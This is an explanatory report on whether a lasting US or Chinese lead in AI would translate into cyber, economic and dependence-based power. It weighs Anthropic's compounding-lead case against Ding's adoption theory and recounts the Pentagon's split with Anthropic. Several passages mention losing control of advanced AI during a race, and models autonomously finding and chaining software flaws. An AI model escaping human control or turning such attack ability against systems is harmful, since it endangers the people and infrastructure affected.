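# What a lasting national lead in AI would mean for security and economic dependence

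## What an AI capability lead is and how it could become power

An AI capability lead is how far one state's best AI systems are ahead of its nearest rival's. Analysts usually measure it by how many months the rival would need to build something as good. The United States and China produce the most capable systems, and every other country buys, rents or downloads what they make. If one of the two stayed ahead for years, it might gain an advantage in attacking and defending computer networks, a larger share of the world's income, and leverage over the states that rely on its technology. Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen and about whether trying to get ahead is wise.

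### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models existing at a given time. The label is relative, so a model can lose it when better ones appear. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples of frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, uses "frontier AI" in nearly the same sense.

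Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. Training is the long process of adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. Inference means running a finished model, which uses compute every time someone asks it a question. Inference takes a large share of the total. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to serve users. A state therefore needs compute both to develop AI and to use it widely.

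An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download and run on their own machines. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls and can switch off, and users send it questions over the internet. Nobody can recall a downloaded file from a foreign government's computers, but the supplier of a closed model can still restrict it, as Merchant (2026) points out in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a study of Australia's position.

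Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer needs many of the teacher's answers, which it can collect through ordinary user accounts, but not the teacher's weights. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities cheaply. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, lists distillation among the ways Chinese developers make up for scarce compute.

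An export control is a law that requires a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons, including foreign persons living in the country that imposes the control. US rules from October 2022 and 2023 restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. In June 2026, the US government applied the same kind of control to two finished models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

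### The layers of the technology and who supplies them

An AI service on a phone or an office computer depends on four layers: chips, the data centres that house them, the models that run there, and the applications that put a model to work on a particular job. (The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from the organisation of mostly rich economies, counts data as a fifth.)

The chip layer is the most international. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), one chip requires thousands of components from companies in dozens of countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, credits a handful of American, Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch firms with much of the engineering.

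| Layer | Main suppliers | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: minerals and materials | China (critical minerals), Japan (wafers, chemicals), Germany (wafers) | JPMorganChase |
| Chips: manufacturing tools | Netherlands (ASML), Japan, United States | JPMorganChase |
| Chips: design | United States (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon), United Kingdom, China (Huawei, Cambricon) | JPMorganChase, Anthropic, Chan |
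| Chips: fabrication and memory | Taiwan (TSMC), South Korea (Samsung), United States (Micron), China (SMIC, Hua Hong) | JPMorganChase, Anthropic, Chan |
| Data centres and cloud services | United States (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle), China (Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent) | Epoch AI, Chan |
| Models | United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI), China (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai) | Epoch AI, Chan |
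| Applications | Software firms, other businesses and public bodies in most countries, often building on American or Chinese models | Chan, Merchant |

Some of these suppliers are chokepoints. They cannot be replaced quickly, so whoever controls them can cut customers off. The best-known example is ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the most advanced tool in chipmaking, which export controls keep out of China. China has a chokepoint of its own in the critical minerals that go into chips.

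Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. Data centres can also be controlled from outside the country they are in. Merchant describes data centres in Australia where American companies run the cloud services and control the chips, which gives the United States most of the control.

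### Four ways of being ahead

A state can lead in released models, unreleased models, compute or adoption, and it can lead in one of these while trailing in another.

Released models are the easiest to compare because testers can give them all the same questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this for the most capable public models from the United States and China, using tests in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Analysts can then express a lead in months by measuring the time between one state's best model reaching a given score and the other's reaching it. The result depends on the tests used. A rival may have caught up in mathematics but still be well behind in cyber security, and a single average would not show this difference.

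Unreleased models are harder to judge. Developers finish a model before they sell it, and they sometimes restrict who can use it or never release it at all. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to users it had vetted. A comparison of public products can therefore understate the lead of a state whose developers hold back their best models, and a rival government has to guess what those models can do. For espionage or war, the relevant model is the best one a government can get, whether or not the public can buy it.

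A lead in compute allows a state's developers to train larger models, test more ideas and serve more customers, but they still have to do those things well.

Adoption is the spread of AI into firms, offices and armed forces. The order of states is quite different here. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI, although it hosts no frontier developer. The United States ranks 21st, at 31.3%. These figures count users but don't measure how much work each user hands over to AI. That may matter more, because the OECD expects large productivity gains only where firms build AI into their core business processes.

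### What makes a lead sustained

A sustained lead lasts through several model generations and does not close when the rival releases its next model. Suppose developers in one state release a better model every six months, and developers in a rival state match each one eight months after it appears. The lead stays at eight months even though the rival eventually matches every model. If the rival's next release instead equalled the leader's newest model, the lead would be gone, however large it had been.

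The length of a lead in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability unless one knows how fast models are improving. Most users may not notice the difference between two products eight months apart when progress is slow, but when it is fast, an eight-month lead may be enough for the leading model to break into a well-defended network that the other cannot.

A country can keep its lead in AI even as its companies overtake one another. The OECD finds that the developers offering the best performance at a given price typically hold that position for only a few months. Yet the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China.

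A lead lasts as long as the leading state improves at least as fast as its rival can copy, buy or reinvent the leader's capabilities. The scarcity of inputs such as advanced chips slows the rival, while distillation, open-weight releases, chip smuggling and espionage help it catch up.

### Three routes from lead to power

A better model gives a state power only if it changes what that state can do to others or refuse them. The three main ways this could happen are through software weaknesses, wealth, and dependence.

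Software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to get in. Security specialists call a flaw unknown to the software's maker a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. A model that reads code well enough can find such flaws without human help and combine several of them into a working attack. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can do this, and warns that if a Chinese developer had got there sooner, Beijing would have had first access to the ability. During the months of a lead, a government with such a model could collect flaws in its rivals' systems while repairing those in its own. An attacker who finds a flaw may still fail to get in. The flaw has to be in a system worth attacking and still be open when the attacker wants to use it, and defenders may have found and closed it by then, perhaps with a model nearly as good. Specialists call the relative advantage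 of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance, and a new model can shift it either way.

A lead in AI could raise a country's income both at home and abroad. At home, firms with better models may produce more with the same staff. Abroad, the leading state's developers may win customers in countries that have no frontier developer, and collect income from them year after year. The OECD thinks that countries with weaker AI industries can still become more productive by adopting the technology, but would capture only a limited share of the profits from developing it. The leading state could spend its extra income on more compute or weapons. But to earn that income from having the best model, firms at home have to reorganise their work around it, which takes time, data and skilled people. Customers abroad also have to prefer it to a cheaper model that does the job well enough.

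Dependence works more slowly. Other states build a foreign technology into their public services, companies and defences until leaving it would be expensive, and the supplier's government can then threaten to withdraw it, ration it or attach conditions. That government can act at several layers, by stopping its developers from serving foreign users, instructing its cloud companies, or refusing licences for chips. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) contrasts this with oil, which a country can buy from many sellers, whereas several layers of AI have only one or two suppliers and no near-term substitute. This leverage could break down if a substitute were available, because a customer who can move to the other producer's models or fall back on an open-weight model has much less to fear. oiip regards open models that keep close to the frontier as the main reason second-tier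 states still have access to advanced AI.

### The states involved, and four views of what a lead is worth

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China producer states and all other countries, to varying degrees, dependent states. In the United States, private companies do most of the AI development. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. An American lead is therefore, in practice, the lead of a few firms that the US government can regulate but does not own. In China, the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it. Chan describes a strong emphasis there on using AI in manufacturing, health care and government services. The dependent states range from the European Union's members,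 Japan, India, South Korea and the Gulf states to countries with hardly any computing infrastructure. Many of them want sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a state controls itself, at one or more layers from chips to applications. They depend on others mainly for models. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea host no frontier developer, but American developers rely on their chips and tools.

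Views differ on what a lead is worth. Anthropic holds that a lead grows over time, because more compute yields better methods and better models help build their successors. Some writers expect this to end in a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the leader can impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. JPMorganChase, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, suggests that adopting a technology widely can matter as much as inventing it first, or more. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing for the lead makes states less secure, because a state that races may be overtaken, set off a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. Woodward and Rogoyski see the danger in dependence itself, because a country that needs foreign models for its cyber defence can lose them within days, whichever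 state leads.

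## The view that a lead compounds into lasting power

Some people expect a lead in AI to grow over time, whereas a lead in most technologies shrinks as rivals copy the leader. They reason that if the leader's models speed up its research more than a rival's models speed up the rival's, the gap will grow with every generation of models until nobody can close it.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

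Anthropic makes this case in its May 2026 paper on the competition between the United States and China. It describes four fronts: which country builds the most capable models ("intelligence"), which makes the most use of AI at home, which supplies the chips and models that the rest of the world runs on, and which stays politically stable while AI changes its economy. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important because it expects better models to win customers and to matter most for the balance of power. The paper defers discussion of political stability.

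The paper's central claim is that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they act soon. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, but called such estimates uncertain. In its view, Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data to compete but lack chips. They stay close by getting around export controls and distilling American models.

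In the first scenario, Washington has stopped both. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the gap is growing, so when an American developer makes a big advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American and allied defenders use the best models to repair their networks and keep Chinese hackers out, and the size of the advantage deters aggression. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese firms sell to a few autocracies. Democracies have time to write the rules for each new ability before their rival has it, and Washington can bargain with Beijing over AI safety and trade from a position of strength. The lead also attracts allies and researchers, which widens it further.

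In the second scenario, the controls stay leaky or get weaker, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than Washington does, which makes up for the slightly weaker models. Chinese military hackers get into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries, because their models are cheap and good enough. Beijing gains influence in those countries as a result. Authoritarian governments shape the norms and use AI to automate repression.

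The United States is ahead in both scenarios, so Anthropic's argument holds only if a lead of a few months is worth very little and a lead of a year or two is worth a great deal.

Anthropic wants Washington to tighten chip controls, including on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking tools. It wants Congress to make clear that distilling American models without permission is illegal, and the government to help developers detect this distillation. It also wants the administration to promote exports of American AI.

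Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its competitors, and export promotion would help it find customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race, is preparing to list on the stock market, and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Anthropic has also used the idea of an uncatchable lead to raise money. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote a pitch deck in which it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. This commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

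Anthropic's position has also shifted since May. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026), and in November he proposed principles for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A leader that slows down gives its rival time to catch up, so his call is hard to reconcile with extending the lead unless the rival slows down too. Amodei still regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that claim "more asserted than demonstrated".

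### From a long lead to a decisive strategic advantage

Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line, and it does not predict that anyone will win outright. Other writers have gone further, arguing that a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the phrase well known, calls the world order this could end in a singleton. It has a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

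In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argued that if AI began improving very rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate systems of roughly human ability from vastly superhuman ones. He argued that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years, and that even nuclear weapons would not protect them, since better sensors and robot-built interceptors could stop their missiles. He wanted Washington to wait until its victory was clear, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted limits on the technology. Anthropic's hope of bargaining from strength is a milder version of the same plan.

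Amadori and colleagues set out the reasoning in steps. AI takes over AI research, and the gap between the leader and everyone else starts to grow. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons and cyber tools that its rivals cannot resist, then stops all other AI programmes by threat or force. The argument fails if any step does, and it also assumes that the leader can control a system much cleverer than its operators. Amadori and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether the winning state would remain stable.

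A leader might not need weapons to gain lasting power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI systems doing research could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, and they describe how a leading country could make a temporary advantage permanent during that time. It could buy up critical minerals and the best sites for power stations before others saw their value, build solar farms on the high seas or in space while the law was still unclear, file huge numbers of patents, and shape international regulation to suit itself. Other countries would then have little left to claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this among the dangers of rapid progress, whichever country does it, whereas Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want the United States to get ahead.

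### How AI research could feed on itself

Developers improve AI largely by experiment. They change how a model learns, train a version with the change, and keep the change if the results are better. Each experiment uses compute, so a developer with more chips can test more ideas and will find more improvements. Better algorithms then get more out of every chip. The developer uses the improved model to write code, run experiments and suggest new ones, so the next model arrives sooner and is even more useful for research. Anthropic's summary is that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Sales of the better model also help pay for more chips.

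A rival can run the same loop with fewer chips and an older model. The gap between the leader and the rival widens only if the leader's loop runs faster. That is likely if the leader keeps its best models to itself, but less likely if the rival can use them for its own research, as Anthropic says Chinese developers do.

There is now a good deal of evidence that AI does AI research, though much of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made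 it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

In another trial, Claude agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

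Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the broadest figure, an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and the share of work Claude leads does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, all the work together would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

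Outsiders can check only part of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had wide access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

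*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the best public test of the feedback loop. It measured whether a model can choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, a kind of judgement that Anthropic still counts as a human strength. A model designed experiments for eight AI research problems, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

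The compounding argument depends on this, because a model that reaches the same result in half the computing time helps a researcher as much as chips that run twice as fast. A state that leads in both models and chips can multiply the two advantages.

But the tasks were easier than real frontier research in several ways. The models did not have to choose which problems to work on, and each task ran on a single chip and came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Models are getting much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the quality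 of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Skill at deciding which problems are worth solving is difficult even to test. For its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic had experienced safety researchers compare 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Experts also disagree about where automated research is heading. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, treats runaway progress as possible and worth preparing for. Some specialists instead see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

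### How a fixed lag can hide a growing gap

A lead of a given number of months is worth more when progress is faster. Suppose some measure of capability multiplies by *g* every year, and the follower is always *L* months behind. The leader's score is then *g* to the power *L*/12 times the follower's. With an eight-month lead, the leader scores about 4.6 times as high as the follower if the measure grows tenfold a year, and about 22 times as high if it grows a hundredfold.

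| Growth per year | Leader's multiple, 8-month lag | Leader's multiple, 12-month lag | Leader's multiple, 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3 | 9 |
| 10-fold | 4.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 30-fold | 9.7 | 30 | 900 |
| 100-fold | 22 | 100 | 10,000 |

The middle rows are close to real trends. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, was growing more than tenfold a year. When they included improvements made after the main training run, their estimate rose to more than thirtyfold a year, based partly on an informal estimate by Anthropic.

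As long as *g* stays the same, so does the ratio. But if AI speeds up its own development and growth goes from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, the leader's advantage rises from 4.6 times to 22 times, even though the follower is still eight months behind.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about whole economies. They imagine two countries on the same path of accelerating growth, where output at time *t* equals *e* to the power *t*², but one country is one unit of time ahead. The leading country's economy is about 20 times as large as the other's at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2. With ordinary exponential growth, where output equals *e* to the power *t*, it would always be about 2.7 times as large.

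However, ten times the effective compute does not make a model ten times as useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective compute increased up to a millionfold between GPT-2, which could barely answer simple questions coherently, and GPT-4, a useful assistant. Measured in powers of ten, a 4.6-fold advantage is about a ninth of that increase, and a 900-fold advantage is about half. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that a two-year lead would differ in kind from a lead of a few months.

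The choice of measure matters just as much. Based on TasteVal's recent trends, a model eight months behind would be about a sixth as efficient with compute as the leader, but the leader's final results would be only about 1.5 times as good. The efficiency gap matters when the two sides are racing to reach a result first, while the gap in final results matters when both have time to finish.

### Diminishing returns, leaks and factories

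Research usually gets harder as a field advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse model this with a standard formula from growth economics, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to *S*^0.75 × *A*^−2.4. *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology already reached. The first exponent means ten times the researchers produce only about 5.6 times the progress, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The second means progress slows as the easy discoveries run out.

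Suppose one state's research effort is always ten times another's, and both efforts keep growing. The leader pulls away at first, but each advance makes the next one harder. Under the formula, its level of technology eventually settles at about twice its rival's, a large and lasting advantage that no longer grows.

The answer changes if AI does the research, because each improvement then adds to the research effort. The gap keeps widening if each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, and otherwise it levels off. Which of these would happen is probably the most important unknown in the argument. The exponents cannot settle this question because they come from estimates for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015. METR reports that both its own and Anthropic's researchers are still very uncertain about how to interpret the internal evidence.

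Progress might also slow down. Anthropic accepts that the upward trends it describes could level off, or that chip production and power grids could hold AI back, though it thinks this unlikely. If the most advanced AI stopped improving, a follower eight months behind would catch up in eight months.

Leaks also weaken the case, because they let the follower share in the leader's progress. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By the company's estimate, this copying has cut the lead by about half. Anthropic is evidently worried about ideas leaking as well as outputs, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.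 A lead that compounds would therefore require much more secrecy than American companies have managed so far.

Finally, a state has to turn a research lead into something it can use. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also count. A rival that saw the gap opening might also attack before it was too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that drug trials and many physical experiments take a fixed amount of time, and that new power stations and high-tech factories take roughly one to three years to build. They still expect very rapid progress, because fields such as mathematics and computer science hardly need laboratories and AI could design far better experiments for the fields that do.

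But their own figures show that a lead brings a much smaller advantage when it depends on physical steps. In one example, automated factories build more automated factories, and the total doubles about every two and a half years. A country eight months ahead on that path would have only about a fifth more factories than its rival. If the doubling time fell to six months, which they think possible once robots pay for themselves quickly enough, the leading country would have two and a half times as many. The same eight months would bring a 22-fold advantage in something growing a hundredfold a year. Power that depends on factories would therefore build up slowly enough for a rival to respond, but work done entirely on computers, such as searching software for flaws, does not have to wait for construction.

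## The view that adoption matters more than the best model

A model adds nothing to a country's output or defences until people use it, and putting it to use can take far longer than building it. Some researchers therefore expect the state that spreads AI most widely through its economy and armed forces to gain the most power, even if its models are slightly worse. They can accept much of what Anthropic says about the speed of AI research and still think a lead of a few months matters very little.

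### Ding's theory of technology and power

Jeffrey Ding sets out this view most fully in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Princeton University Press, 2024). Ding studied how three industrial revolutions changed the ranking of the great powers. In a 2025 interview with ECIPE, a Brussels trade-policy institute, he said all the evidence pointed away from the usual explanation, which he calls the leading-sector theory.

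According to the leading-sector theory, a breakthrough creates a few new industries that grow very fast, such as cotton textiles in the first industrial revolution or chemicals in the second. The country that makes the breakthrough dominates those industries while its rivals lack the know-how, and the profits from that early period put it decisively ahead of them. A government that believes this will try to make the next breakthrough first and then guard it.

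Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, keep improving, and need further inventions before they bring large gains. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, which took decades. A country that wants such gains needs many ordinary engineers more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. In Ding's article *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, the decisive factor is whether a country's institutions "widen the base of engineering skills" that go with the technology.

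| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the advantage appears | Early, soon after the breakthrough | Late, often decades afterwards |
| Where growth comes from | A few new industries | Modest gains in many industries |
| What the winner does better | Invents first and keeps rivals out | Spreads the technology faster |
| What the winner needs | Top researchers and firms in the new industries | Many people with enough skill to apply the technology |

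A technology used across much of the economy can add more to national growth than a fast-growing new industry. For example, a new industry that makes up 2% of an economy and grows by 20% a year adds 0.4 percentage points to national growth. A technology that raises output by 1% a year in industries making up 80% of the economy adds 0.8 points, twice as much, even though its effect on each industry is small.

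### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Japan is the most useful of Ding's cases for thinking about AI, because the technology was computing and the leader was the United States. In the 1980s Japanese firms excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics. These were the leading sectors, so the leading-sector theory implied that Japan would become the dominant economic power, as many Americans feared. Instead, Japan's growth slowed sharply in the 1990s, and American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the decade.

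*From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, summarises Ding's explanation that American employers were better at working computers into ordinary jobs because the country had a broad supply of software engineers and computer scientists. Japan had fewer people who could use good hardware to run businesses better. A Japanese firm that sold memory chips earned money on each sale, but an American retailer that used computers to track its stock saved money every year.

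The Japanese case has weaknesses. Japan's stock and property bubble burst at the start of the 1990s and left its banks with bad loans for years, which would have held back growth however well its firms used computers. A defender of the leading-sector theory could also reply that the leading sectors that mattered turned out to be microprocessors and packaged software, which American firms dominated. Two other historical cases and a statistical analysis support Ding's argument, but three industrial revolutions are a small sample.

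Computers then also differed from AI now in that American firms could buy Japanese chips freely. Ding's theory works best when a technology crosses borders easily. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) draws the lesson that no country can monopolise a technology like AI. Open-weight models make that more likely. But if the leading state could keep everyone else far from the frontier for years, its rivals would have much less to adopt.

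### China's AI Plus programme

Chinese policy follows similar reasoning. According to Chan, policymakers in Beijing want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries and services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Their AI Plus programme covers drug discovery, scientific research, education, manufacturing, health care and government. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure use, so China could meet them without its firms becoming more productive.

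Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress" than their American rivals. In testimony, Chan names three: efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

Efficiency matters because a model that is cheap to run can go into more products. Many Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text. Developers also use quantisation, which stores a model's weights as less precise numbers so that the model needs less memory and computing time. Alibaba has heavily quantised its Qwen models, although some research finds that very low precision makes a model worse.

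Many Chinese firms publish their models' weights to encourage adoption. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. But firms outside China also benefit. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent, so an American firm gets the productivity gain from a Chinese invention, as Ding's theory would predict.

China is strongest in manufacturing. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, reports that China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without workers. Chan adds that the robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on their assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots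 by hand to produce training data. Robotics is also a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion state investment fund. But so far these figures mostly measure production and spending, and the humanoids on assembly lines are experiments. American companies still lead in self-driving cars and have some of the best AI models for robots, though Chan worries that they may struggle to build the machines in large numbers.

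China's choices are weaker evidence for Ding's theory than they look, because its developers are short of advanced chips and money and had little alternative. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A developer that cannot afford to compete on size will compete on price whether or not it thinks the best model matters. Ding's theory also doesn't imply that China will win, since he has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy.

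### How long armed forces take to absorb a new model

The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, cites estimates that the best open Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. It calls this lead "effectively meaningless" for military purposes because armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle.

Much of the delay has little to do with the model. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that soldiers trust. A battlefield system needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may authorise what, records that investigators can check, and connections to older equipment. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract gives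 the Pentagon only cloud access to its models, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or sensors.

But slow adoption alone does not cancel a lead. If American models are eight months ahead and both armed forces take three years to field a new one, American forces will still be using models eight months ahead of China's. Chinese forces would have better models only if China fielded them more than eight months faster than the United States. If China took two years and the United States took three, Chinese forces' models would be four months ahead.

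The argument therefore depends on whether China adopts AI faster. Kahl and Mitre think it has a structural advantage, because the state requires civilian companies to work with the armed forces, while American agencies buy slowly and don't get early access to new models. The Cipher Brief goes further, asserting that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow". Its main example of a Chinese developer doing so is DeepSeek, which is helping to modernise the army's health-care system, a use far removed from combat. Even if the state can enlist a company, China's forces also need clean data and trusted equipment for a system to work.

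Anthropic's case for a lead depends on much quicker adoption, at least in network defence. That is plausible, because a small team can start looking for software flaws as soon as it has access to the model. Adoption can also be quick in ordinary office work. The Defense Department said in a statement reported by DW that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the first five months, and that the platform had cut many tasks from months to days. The first figure includes anyone who used the platform, however briefly, and neither figure measures fighting strength.

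### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

A government can also lose access to its own country's best models in a dispute with their developer. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the US government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked for wording that permitted "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), but Anthropic refused to lift the restrictions.

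On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had reserved for foreign adversaries. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), Hegseth also ordered contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic and gave the company six months to hand its work to another supplier. Anthropic replied that the label could apply only to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

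Within two weeks, a Pentagon memo allowed for exemptions beyond the six months. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer, who expected many requests because most suppliers would struggle to certify that their supply chains contained nothing from Anthropic, even in open-source code.

US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran at the time. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving to other products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). As of September, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

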